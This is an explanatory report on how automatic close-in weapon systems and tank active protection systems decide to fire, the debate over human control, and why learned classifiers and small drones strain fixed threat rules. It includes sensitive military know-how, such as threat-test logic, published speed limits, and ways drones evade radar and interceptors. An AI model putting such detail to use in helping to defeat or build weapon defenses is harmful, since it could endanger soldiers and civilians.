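# Machine-learning classifiers in automatic point defenses

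## How does an automatic point defense decide to fire?

A point defense is a weapon that protects one ship, vehicle or site from objects about to hit it. Two kinds can fire without a human order for each shot. The first is the close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range gun or missile mount on a warship, usually radar-guided, that serves as the ship's last defense. The second is the active protection system (APS), which is fitted to tanks and other armored vehicles and intercepts incoming rockets and missiles just before they reach the hull. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defense back to the Second World War and the oldest APS in its data to 1978.

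The American Phalanx is the best-known CIWS. It combines a six-barrel 20-millimeter Gatling gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer in a single mount that bolts onto the deck. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier Coral Sea, and 24 allied navies also use it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy taps RTX Raytheon to upgrade radar-guided MK 15 Phalanx*.

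Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, does a similar job for a tank. In its original form, which Lappin describes in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*, four radar antennas around the turret cover all directions. Two rotating launchers each fire a plate of explosively formed projectiles, small metal slugs that an explosion shapes and throws. A mechanical arm then loads a fresh plate.

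### From the first echo to cease-fire

Phalanx begins an engagement with detection by its search radar, which turns 90 times a minute and so sweeps each direction every two-thirds of a second. The radar sends out pulses and picks up the reflections. Waves, rain and land also reflect pulses, so the radar filters out echoes from things that are not moving and passes on only the remaining echoes that are strong enough to stand out from the noise.

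A single echo gives little more than a position. To get a course, the computer has to match each new echo with earlier ones from the same object. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, moves 200 meters between sweeps. From the matched echoes the computer builds a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and course. Every later step uses the track, so a mistake in it, such as merging two objects into one, carries through to the gun.

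Threat evaluation comes next. The computer compares the track with a set of written limits and either discards it or keeps it as a threat. It then moves to assignment, which means choosing which weapon will engage which threat. In a large air defense network, this is a hard problem shared by several operators and their computers, as Roux and van Vuuren (2007) describe in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*. A Phalanx mount has only one gun, so the computer only has to choose the order in which to engage threats. SIPRI reports that such systems generally engage the most imminent threat first. This may not be the nearest one. A missile 8 kilometers away traveling at 600 meters per second will arrive in about 13 seconds, before one that is 6 kilometers away traveling at 300 meters per second.

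According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the search radar picks up the target at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2. The 300-meter-per-second missile covers the full 10 miles in about a minute and is some ten to twelve seconds away when the gun opens fire. Other public accounts say the gun opens fire nearer to one mile, which fits better with the maximum effective range of 1,625 yards that NavWeaps gives for the ammunition.

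The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. At that rate its 1,550-round magazine lasts 21 seconds, enough for several engagements according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. The rounds contain no explosive, so they have to hit the missile itself. Phalanx corrects its aim by closed-loop spotting, much as a gunner does by watching tracer rounds. The radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the incoming target, the computer measures the gap between them, and the mount moves the gun to close it.

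The system uses kill assessment to determine when to stop firing at a target. According to NavWeaps, the computer counts a target as dead if it vanishes from the radar, because it has blown up or hit the sea, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks apart. The gun then turns to the next threat or ceases fire. This test also relies on motion, so the radar can show whether the target still flies like a missile but not whether its warhead still works.

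Trophy goes through the same sequence in a fraction of a second. Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a datasheet from Rafael's American partner, lists four stages: threat detection, tracking, countermeasure activation and neutralization. The radar detects and classifies the object, and the computer calculates where it could be intercepted and alerts the crew. If the object endangers the vehicle, a launcher turns and fires. Trophy gets one aimed burst per plate, with no stream of bullets to correct, so nearly all of the accuracy has to come from the track.

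### The rules that pick out a threat

According to its published threat logic, Phalanx treats an object as a threat only if it is getting closer, could hit the ship, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum. NavWeaps and SIPRI both list these three tests, but they are not independent sources, since SIPRI cites the NavWeaps article for the list.

They also differ on the second test. In SIPRI's version the computer checks whether the object will hit if it keeps to its predicted path. In the NavWeaps version it checks whether the object could still maneuver to hit. The difference is easiest to see with a little geometry. Take a ship at rest and an object at range R, flying in a straight line at speed v, and let θ be the angle between its course and the direct line to the ship. Then:

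- the range shrinks at a rate of v × cos θ, so the object is closing whenever θ is less than 90 degrees;
- the predicted miss distance, meaning how far from the ship the object will pass, is R × sin θ.

A missile 5 kilometers away and flying 30 degrees off a direct course to the ship would miss by 2.5 kilometers if it flew straight, so the straight-line test classes it as harmless. But if it flies at 300 meters per second and can turn at ten times the acceleration of gravity, its turning radius is only about 900 meters, which leaves it enough room to turn back and hit the ship. The maneuver test flags that missile, but it also treats many more passing aircraft as possible threats, because they could turn toward the ship as well.

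Together, the limits define the engagement envelope, meaning the objects the system will fire at and the conditions under which it will fire. Besides the three threat tests, the envelope depends on the range at which the gun may open fire and the directions in which it may point; software and mechanical stops keep Phalanx from shooting into its own ship. A track must satisfy every condition, so tightening a limit can only remove objects from the envelope and loosening one can only add them. An engineer with the list of limits and a pocket calculator can work out whether a given track lies inside the envelope.

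Suppose a ship's gun opens fire at 4 kilometers, and only on an object that is approaching, is predicted to pass within 200 meters of the ship, and is moving at between 150 and 1,000 meters per second. None of these numbers comes from a real weapon. Three objects approach the ship: an anti-ship missile skimming the sea half a degree off the direct line, an airliner cruising at 10 kilometers on a course straight overhead, and a gull heading for the mast.

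| | Missile | Airliner | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range now | 8 km | 15 km | 800 m |
| Closing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted miss distance (limit 200 m) | 70 m: pass | 10 km: fail | Near zero: pass |
| Speed (limits 150–1,000 m/s) | 290 m/s: pass | 240 m/s: pass | 12 m/s: fail |
| Within 4 km? | In 14 seconds | Never | Already |
| Result | Gun fires at 4 km | No fire | No fire |

The airliner flies well above the minimum speed, because jets and subsonic anti-ship missiles fly at similar speeds, but the gun doesn't fire at it because of its path. The gull is close, closing and on a collision course, so only the minimum speed stops the gun from firing at it. If that minimum were lowered to 10 meters per second, the gull would be inside the envelope.

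The rules in the table select objects by their motion, without identifying them, and work to the extent that few harmless objects move the same way. A business jet flying low and straight at the ship at 160 meters per second would pass every test and cause a false engagement, meaning fire at something that is not a threat. Phalanx does not read the transponder signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, according to NavWeaps, and SIPRI notes that equipment for doing so is uncommon on CIWS. Instead, crews of air defense systems usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations and mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

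A system with a written envelope can also malfunction. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the radar-reflecting strips that ships launch as a decoy, and four rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri about three miles away. No one was hurt. A drifting cloud should be too slow to pass any sensible speed test, and NavWeaps attributes the incident to a malfunction.

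Active protection systems use the same kind of logic to defend vehicles. SIPRI describes them as identifying threats by speed and trajectory, much as a CIWS does. Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS* (2018), based on an interview with a Rafael executive, reports that Trophy's computer first screens out bullets and birds, then fires only if what remains will probably hit. A tank is only a few meters wide, so the predicted miss distance has to be far more precise than on a ship. Some designs also compare sensor data with stored examples. *Fast acting active protection system*, a BAE Systems patent by Schade, Winant and colleagues (2007), describes sensors that confirm an object is moving toward the vehicle and a computer that compares the data with launch profiles held in memory. Those profiles are still fixed entries, and the patented design may differ from anything in service.

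Public sources describe fairly well which quantities the computer tests, but give little information about the numbers. Phalanx's real speed limits are not public. SIPRI says the parameters both families use to rank targets are classified, and can only guess that they include time to impact and the nature of the projectile. Rafael would not tell Lappin how it had upgraded Trophy to deal with threats from above. Much of the other available information comes from manufacturers. Leonardo DRS's datasheet, for example, claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no figure.

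### What the crew sets, and what it can stop

Phalanx has two main firing modes. In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole sequence, from search to kill assessment, while an operator watches and can break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then displays a recommendation and waits for the operator to fire. Specialists call manual mode "human in the loop" and automatic mode "human on the loop"; a plainer term for the latter is "operator-supervised". SIPRI assumes that CIWS normally run in operator-supervised mode, as weapons of last resort, but found too little public information on navies' rules to confirm it.

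The newer Block 1B version, from 1999, has an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. RTX's *Last line of defense* explains that operators can use the camera to track and identify a target by eye before engaging it. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the gun fires at surface targets in bursts of no more than 50 rounds, with a pause between bursts. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists a rate of 3,000 rounds a minute for such targets, so a 50-round burst lasts one second. Operators have time to look at boats and helicopters, which are also much harder than missiles to tell apart from innocent traffic by speed and course.

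Much of the human control over an automatic engagement happens before a target appears. The crew loads the gun, chooses the mode and can adjust the minimum and maximum speeds, so it partly sets the envelope. A wrong setting can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released after a records request, found that the ship's Phalanx was still in standby and that the technician assigned to operate it had left the combat center on personal business. Stark never fired a weapon. This was a missed threat, meaning a failure to fire at a real threat, but the threat logic did not contribute to it.

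Operators can also make mistakes under manual control. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a gunnery target; both crew members ejected safely. According to NavWeaps, a review board concluded that the Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

A vehicle's crew has even less of a role in the decision. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 meters away at 300 meters per second arrives in a third of a second, about as long as a person needs to react to a light. All 17 active protection systems in SIPRI's data can therefore run the whole sequence alone. The crew can switch the system off or set conditions in advance, but it cannot realistically veto a particular shot. Trophy's users, for example, define protection zones around the vehicle and safety zones for friendly troops.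 Published details suggest that Trophy on an unmanned vehicle shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

### Rules that no one writes

In the tests described so far, engineers chose the quantities to measure and set the limits. A learned classifier is software that instead sorts objects into classes using patterns fitted to example data. Its developers collect many radar tracks or camera images, label each one as a drone, a bird, an aircraft and so on, and run a training procedure that adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Given data on the gull, the finished classifier might return "bird" with a score of 0.94. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the boundary between bird and drone, and no single number in the software represents that boundary the way 150 meters per second represents a minimum speed. In a point defense, such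 a classifier could take over threat evaluation or add one more test to the existing ones, while the radar, tracker and gun work as before.

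## Why were these systems accepted as fully automatic?

Automatic point defenses spread widely, and for decades few people objected. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defenses in 2017. It also listed 154 weapons that automate some part of targeting, 49 of which could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Only ten countries had developed or bought vehicles with active protection systems.

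Estimates vary with what researchers count. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, Center for a New American Security, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries were using or developing defenses with an operator-supervised mode for attacks that come with little warning. SIPRI's count of 89 is broader and includes semi-automatic systems and missiles as old as the Soviet S-75 of 1957. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate of 2,000 systems in more than 45 states for shipboard close-in weapons alone.

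Even opponents of autonomous weapons came to accept some of these defenses. In 2012, as Bode and Watts recount, Human Rights Watch described Phalanx and Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets, as forerunners of the weapons it wanted to ban. By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, wrote that both seemed to stay "within the bounds of meaningful human control". The coalition proposes a treaty requiring such control, which means that people should understand and decide on a use of force, and not merely press a button when a computer prompts them. It based its judgment of the two systems on their tight limits, their fairly controlled surroundings, their use against munitions rather than people, and the presence of a person who can override them. The U.S. Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception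 for such defenses on similar grounds.

These reasons are of different kinds, and some would no longer hold if the software changed. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), divides controls on an automatic weapon into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and human supervision. The table applies these categories to six arguments for full automation and shows whether each argument depends on fixed rules.

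| Argument | Who makes it | What it concerns | Does it need fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person has no time to decide | Scharre and Horowitz; SIPRI | Supervision | No |
| The targets are objects, not people | Scharre and Horowitz; Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | The weapon | Partly |
| Few civilians are nearby | SIPRI; Boulanin and colleagues | The surroundings | No |
| The weapon has a short reach and stays with what it protects | Scharre and Horowitz | The weapon and its surroundings | No |
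| The rules show in advance what it will fire at | Boulanin and colleagues | The weapon | Yes |
| An operator can switch it off | Scharre and Horowitz; Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Supervision | Partly |

### Why no one approves each shot

Scharre and Horowitz apply the argument from time only to attacks so fast that a person could not approve each engagement and still defend effectively. These include barrages as well as single missiles, since several missiles arriving together leave even less time for each. For vehicles, SIPRI cites figures from a U.S. congressional report. An active protection system that reacts in 300 milliseconds, about as fast as a person can, is able to stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 meters away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 meters.

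The need for speed is a reason to want automation, but it doesn't show that automation is safe. A gun that fired at everything in range would be just as fast. The argument therefore applies equally to any software, whether learned or written by hand. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, used it to argue for more artificial intelligence in missile defense, saying that the speeds involved left no other answer. The argument also requires a fast threat. An object flying at 30 meters per second takes ten times as long to cover the same distance to a ship as a missile flying at 300 meters per second.

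### Objects, not people

Under the law of armed conflict, people must tell military targets from civilian ones, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. They cannot hand these duties to a machine. Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack with an automatic weapon as starting when someone switches the weapon on, because from then on anything that fits its target description is in danger. That person must therefore make these judgments before a target has appeared.

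That is feasible for an incoming missile, which is military by nature and will still be military when the gun fires. A bridge, by contrast, is a military target only while an army uses it. Boulanin and colleagues also describe a strict ethical view under which a person must reason about every use of force. They suggest that even this view might allow an exception for uninhabited military objects such as missiles, rockets and drones.

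The Super aEgis II, a gun turret that detects people, shows how much this argument matters to buyers, because the argument does not apply to it. SIPRI notes that such sentry guns resemble close-in weapons but use smaller ammunition. DODAAM, the turret's South Korean maker, designed it to run the whole sequence on its own, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire, and it reported that every user had chosen that mode.

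With fixed rules, the assurance that a gun fires only at objects takes almost no extra work. A minimum speed of 150 meters per second, as in the earlier example, excludes anyone on foot or in a boat, so the computer doesn't have to recognize people. It does not exclude people in aircraft, such as the low-flying business jet discussed earlier. If a learned classifier chooses the targets instead, the assurance depends on the accuracy of its labels, because a gun described as firing only at drones will fire at whatever the classifier labels a drone.

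### Empty surroundings and a short reach

Few civilians are likely to be near a warship that is under missile attack, and navies can reduce the number further. Boulanin and colleagues describe forces using radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away while an automatic defense is on. Designers have also adjusted weapons to their surroundings. On a ship, Phalanx can engage fast attack boats, but its land-based version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting bystanders or the wrong target.

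The argument is weaker for tanks, which may fight in towns with infantry walking beside them. By 2017 the United States, a pioneer of active protection, had still not formally fielded a system. According to SIPRI, its military worried about countermeasures, very short reaction times, and the danger to civilians and friendly troops, since many designs fire explosive rounds. Israel's Trophy system, however, reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza conflict.

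Automatic defenses were also limited in where they were used and how far they could reach. Scharre and Horowitz observe that militaries have used them only at fixed sites or on crewed vehicles and ships. They contrast this with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies a search pattern and dives on any enemy radar it finds. The Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours and has a range of 500 kilometers, while Phalanx can hit targets only within a circle of about 7 square kilometers. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the Harpy differs from a homing missile in how long and how widely it searches, and that its recognition software need not be more sophisticated.

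Both arguments would still hold if the gun used a learned classifier. If the sea around a ship is empty, a wrong label harms no one, and a gun's range depends on its ammunition. But stray rounds fly beyond the effective range, as the Missouri incident showed. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can lawfully operate in most circumstances, particularly over large areas, in changing surroundings or for long periods. A ship's gun covers only a small area, but its crew may want it in automatic mode for as long as an attack seems possible, which could be a long time.

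### Knowing in advance what it will fire at

Predictability here means how well developers and users can say beforehand what a system will and will not fire at. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it is needed because the law requires users to be able to limit the effects of their weapons. Users can do this only if they can reasonably foresee how a weapon will behave in the circumstances. Even a system that follows a fixed rule, such as "if x happens, do y", can still surprise its users, because they do not know when or where x will happen.

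An officer about to put a Phalanx in automatic mode therefore has to consider both the envelope and the traffic. Because the envelope is written down, the officer only has to ask whether anything harmless nearby could be fast, closing and on course to hit the ship. A person with a good picture of local air traffic can answer that. If a learned classifier decides, the officer must also know which harmless objects the software might mistake for a threat, and no list of limits provides that information. Of the six arguments, this is the only one that rests wholly on fixed rules, but it also supports others, because fixed rules allow the officer to judge whether the surroundings are empty enough.

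Boulanin and colleagues raise two worries about machine learning. Some weapons could keep learning after activation and change what they select, which critics call "unpredictable by design". Other software may stay the same in use but still work in ways no one can explain. Developers can avoid the first problem by freezing a classifier before they field it, but this does not solve the second. They mention excluding machine-learning systems altogether as one possible ethical safeguard.

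In 2017 militaries were close to such an exclusion in practice. SIPRI found that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experimental research, partly for lack of training data and partly because no one could be sure how the software would react to inputs very unlike its training examples. But a later policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, reports that militaries already use weapons with AI target recognition, including some loitering munitions, though usually with a person's approval.

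The usual vocabulary can hide the change from fixed rules to a trained network. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to its operator as independent dimensions. By their definitions, a gun that selects its own targets while a person watches is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", whether it uses three speed and course tests or a trained network to identify threats. This is a sensible way to define supervision, but it means a defense can keep its old label, and the acceptance that goes with it, after losing the predictability that was part of the reason people accepted it.

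### The operator with the off switch

Scharre and Horowitz suggest that physical access may matter most. Operators are on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can shut it down by hand even if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, and that a tank crew almost always would be. They claim only that the operator can prevent the next one.

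People are also poor at monitoring automatic systems. Drawing on research into automation, Boulanin and colleagues describe three common failures. Operators stop checking a system that is usually right, and they disregard one that has raised false alarms. When something goes wrong after hours of quiet, they cannot work out what is happening quickly enough to act.

A learned classifier doesn't change the switch, but it may make it harder for the operator to know when to use it. An operator who sees a Phalanx turn toward something drifting on the wind can tell at once that the system has malfunctioned, because its rules exclude slow objects. But if a classifier labels a distant speck a drone with a score of 0.94, the operator may have no better evidence than the data the classifier used.

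British statements show how broadly supervision can be interpreted. Lord Astor of Hever, a defense minister, told Parliament in 2014 that people acquire almost all targets in British operations, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and that even with those a person must authorize the release of weapons. That could mean approving each engagement or switching on automatic mode. Britain has also defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction". Enemark points out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, that this seems to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI, while a broader definition like the one the ICRC adopted in 2021 covers some existing weapons. Under the British definition, Phalanx is not autonomous and would not become autonomous if a drone classifier were added.

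### The objection from Bode and Watts

Bode and Watts think this record of acceptance is part of the problem. They catalogued 28 air defense systems, operated by at least 60 states, and examined five disasters in detail. As militaries upgrade their defenses, they argue, machines take over more of the work and operators move from controlling to monitoring. The few tasks left to operators are very hard, since they have only seconds to interpret a complicated system's output and judge whether it is right. Because militaries treat this arrangement as routine, it comes to look like adequate human control, although no one has debated it in public. Diplomats who try to write a standard for future weapons then start from a low level of human control.

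They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's choice. They give this relationship between operator and system priority over limits on the weapon or its surroundings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, accepted Phalanx largely because of such limits. The two sides disagree about whether careful choices made beforehand can replace judgment at the moment of firing.

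Bode and Watts's most telling case is the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020. Hours after Iran had attacked bases housing U.S. troops in Iraq, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile launcher shot down the airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Superiors had warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. The crew tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts argue that such snap decisions are a normal part of operating these systems, so the fault lies in how militaries design and use them.

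The same case also supports the defenders of fixed rules. Bode and Watts infer that the crew was probably firing manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the launcher's criteria. If so, the launcher would not have fired on the aircraft under its written rules, and the crew overrode them. Something similar happened in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly reported a climbing aircraft that was transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew took it for a diving attacker.

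The other cases are the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and two friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot batteries in 2003. All five involve larger missile systems and crewed aircraft. None involves a close-in gun, and the study leaves out active protection systems to keep its scope clear. The study therefore mainly weakens the argument about the off switch and has little bearing on the arguments about reach and surroundings.

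The claim about a spreading norm is harder to test because, according to the paper that makes it, policymakers rarely state the norm. The Campaign's change of tone between 2012 and 2020 fits the claim, although the coalition may simply have judged Phalanx's safeguards adequate. The claim fits less well with the buyers of sentry guns, who still wanted a person to approve fire at people some thirty years after Phalanx entered service.

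### Necessity and long service

Defenders of the practice usually argue that these weapons are necessary and have proved themselves. Scharre and Horowitz made this argument six years before Bode and Watts published, so they were not replying to them directly. They call automatic defenses essential to surviving in modern warfare, and add that any rule that would cover weapons in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" has almost certainly missed what is new about autonomy.

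Necessity is the stronger half of this defense. A fast missile leaves too little time for careful human judgment, so turning off automatic mode mostly means that the missile gets through, as two did when the Stark's Phalanx was in standby. No one can question a computer's choice in a third of a second, so the conditions that Bode and Watts set, if applied strictly, would seem to rule out active protection for vehicles altogether. A critic who accepts that result also has to accept that tank crews would die without the protection.

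Long service is weaker evidence of safety, because point defenses spend most of their time waiting. SIPRI noted in 2017 that active protection systems had seen only limited combat, so little was known about their effects on civilians and friendly troops. The record also covers only a particular kind of weapon. Phalanx ignored gulls for forty years because they were too slow, so its record does not show how often a classifier that has to consider slow objects would mistake a gull for a drone.

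## Why do small drones strain the fixed rules?

Most makers keep the speed limits their systems use to identify threats secret, but the catalogue sheet *Arena-E Active Protection System* gives them for the export version of Arena, a 1990s Russian system for armored vehicles. The radar detects objects 50 meters away, and the computer fires at those moving at between 70 and 700 meters per second. It screens out anything slower, as well as bullets, shell splinters, and objects that are moving away or will miss. According to Army Guide, an online reference on land weapons, the slow objects include debris from shells that burst near the vehicle.

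A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 meters per second is well within those limits, but a small drone is too slow. The Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, a 2026 solicitation from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, calls for guns that can hit small drones moving at under 30 meters per second "or faster". An Arena-E that followed its published limits would not fire at a drone flying at 30 meters per second, even if the drone reached the hull.

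### Slow, agile and faint

The tests based on an object's course work little better than the speed test. A drone hovering 200 meters from a ship is not getting closer, so it fails the closing test until it starts its attack. The straight-line test relies on an object's present course to predict where it will be a few seconds later. This is reasonable for a missile, which had a turning radius of 900 meters in the earlier example, but a drone flying at 20 meters per second and turning at the acceleration of gravity has a radius of only about 40 meters. Engineers could use the maneuver test instead, but almost any drone nearby could turn and hit the ship, so the test would exclude very little.

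Some attacking drones never fly a collision course. In October 2023 Hamas used drones to drop small munitions on Israeli Merkava tanks, as The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* recounts. A grenade dropped from 100 meters lands at about 44 meters per second, below Arena-E's published minimum of 70. Even without air resistance, it would have to fall 250 meters to reach that speed. It also comes from above, where active protection systems have traditionally had poor coverage. Rafael has acknowledged Trophy's limits against steep attacks, and in 2024 it announced an upgrade to counter them. It is unclear whether the tank crews had Trophy switched on in October 2023.

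Small drones are also hard for radar to detect. An object's radar cross-section describes the strength of its echo as the cross-sectional area of a metal ball that would return the same echo. *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024) puts most commercial drones below 0.1 square meters. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that small, slow objects, including birds and consumer drones, often have cross-sections below 0.01 square meters and typically fly at 5 to 20 meters per second. Detection range grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar that can just detect a 1-square-meter aircraft at 10 kilometers would detect a 0.01-square-meter drone at about 3 kilometers.

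That estimate assumes a clear sky. Near the ground, the filter that removes echoes from the landscape may remove the drone too, because it detects only movement toward or away from the antenna. A drone crossing the antenna's line of sight at right angles at 7 meters per second, one of the targets in the American solicitation, has no such movement, so the threat logic may never get a track to test.

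### What a lower limit lets in

The obvious fix is to lower the minimum speed. The table shows roughly which objects a system would then count as fast enough to be a threat. Only the 70-meter limit comes from a real weapon. The speeds of aircraft and birds are typical values.

| Minimum speed | Threats it admits | Harmless objects it admits |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m/s | Rockets and missiles | Jets |
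| 40 m/s | Also propeller-driven attack drones that cruise at about 50 m/s | Also light aircraft at cruising speed |
| 25 m/s | Also fast small drones | Also light aircraft coming in to land, and fast friendly drones |
| 5 m/s | Also most other small drones in forward flight | Also most birds in flight, and friendly quadcopters |
| None | Also hovering drones | Also anything drifting on the wind |

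An upper limit on radar cross-section could exclude some harmless objects, such as light aircraft, which usually reflect far more radar energy than a quadcopter. It would do little to exclude birds. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) notes that drones and birds can have comparable cross-sections and nearly identical speeds and trajectories. Friendly drones are even harder to exclude, because they may be the same model as the enemy's, and no measurement of speed, course or reflection can show who is flying them.

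How much this matters depends on the weapon's reach. Light aircraft rarely come within 50 meters of a tank, but birds do, and a ship's gun that reaches beyond a kilometer has to deal with both. Arena-E's makers put the danger zone for infantry accompanying a tank at 20 to 30 meters, so firing at a bird could injure the soldiers the tank is supporting as well as waste a round.

### How much time a drone leaves

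A slow target at least gives the defender more time. The American solicitation calls for a system that detects a drone at about 600 meters and engages it no closer than about 100 meters. A drone flying at 30 meters per second covers those 500 meters in about 17 seconds. The table compares this case with a rocket and with three harder drone attacks, whose speeds and distances are illustrative.

| Attack | Distance covered | Speed | Time available |
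|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired from 100 m | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.3 s |
| One drone, detected at 600 m | 500 m | 30 m/s | 17 s |
| One fast drone, detected at 600 m | 500 m | 100 m/s | 5 s |
| One drone, detected at 200 m | 100 m | 30 m/s | 3.3 s |
| Six drones together, detected at 600 m | 500 m | 30 m/s | 17 s, or under 3 s each |

Trophy needs under a second to engage a target, so a person could spend most of the 17 seconds looking at a camera image, and the solicitation requires a human in the loop. Seventeen seconds is still a short time to decide; the Iranian crew that mistakenly shot down Flight 752 had about ten. The argument that a person has no time to decide is strong for rockets, but it does not apply to a single slow drone seen at a good distance.

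Attackers can take that time away, for example by using faster drones. Russia already sends jet-powered drones against Ukraine, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026) reports, although these attack cities and ports more than single vehicles.

Late detection has the same effect, and it is probably more common. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* cites British tests in which standard airport radar could not reliably track small quadcopters beyond 500 meters. Military radars may do better, but a drone can hide behind a tree line until it is much closer. In heavy clutter, operators or software must raise the radar's threshold to limit false alarms, which hides weak echoes. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable have no radio link to jam and no control signal for radio detectors to pick up.

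The number of drones strains the operator most. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, cites Ukrainian air force figures of 1,437 Russian attack drones and decoys in one week in the summer of 2026. Those attacks were spread across a country, but a much smaller group can overwhelm the person guarding one vehicle. The table's figure for six drones assumes that the operator loses no time switching between them.

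### What has happened in combat

The clearest case comes from eastern Ukraine, where Russia sent tanks with Arena-M into an assault near Dobropillia in late July 2026. Russia had adapted Arena-M, the modernized version of Arena, to intercept first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Vranic and Barton analyzed video of one tank apparently firing at an approaching drone in *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone specialist who spoke to the unit involved, said Arena-M shot down seven drones before it ran out of ammunition, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s tank shield shot down seven drones* (2026). More drones then destroyed the tank.

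Euromaidan Press reports that each vehicle took 15 to 20 drones to kill, while the Institute for the Study of War writes that the system raised the number needed by 15 to 20. Putiata commented, "Unfortunately, it works." Both figures come from Ukrainian sources, who had little reason to overstate a Russian weapon's effectiveness.

Here the defense could detect at least some of the drones, and the attackers beat it by sending many of them. Arena-M has only 12 launchers, and no classifier can protect the tank once they are empty. If all 12 were loaded, five rounds produced no reported kill. Those rounds may have missed, or the computer may have fired twice at one drone or at something other than a drone. Better recognition would help only in the last case.

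Evidence from Lebanon is harder to interpret because Hezbollah uses drones against troops as well as vehicles, so the losses do not measure how well Trophy works. *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Hezbollah claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks between March and August 2026, increasingly with fiber-optic drones that reportedly cost $300 to $400 each. One strike in August seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers.

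Yuri Lyamin, an analyst at a Moscow think tank, says in *Комплекс активной защиты "Арена-М" показывает себя лучше зарубежных аналогов* (2026) that Trophy was seen intercepting anti-tank missiles in Lebanon but not reacting to FPV drones. The article appeared in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, and Lyamin was arguing that the Russian system is better. Combat videos also rarely show whether a system was on. Rafael told a conference in January 2025 that Trophy had intercepted drones in tests after software upgrades and minor hardware changes, according to Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025). Its representative added that Trophy alone could not be responsible for defending ground forces against drones. Neither side is neutral, and a successful test does not show how many tanks had the upgrade.

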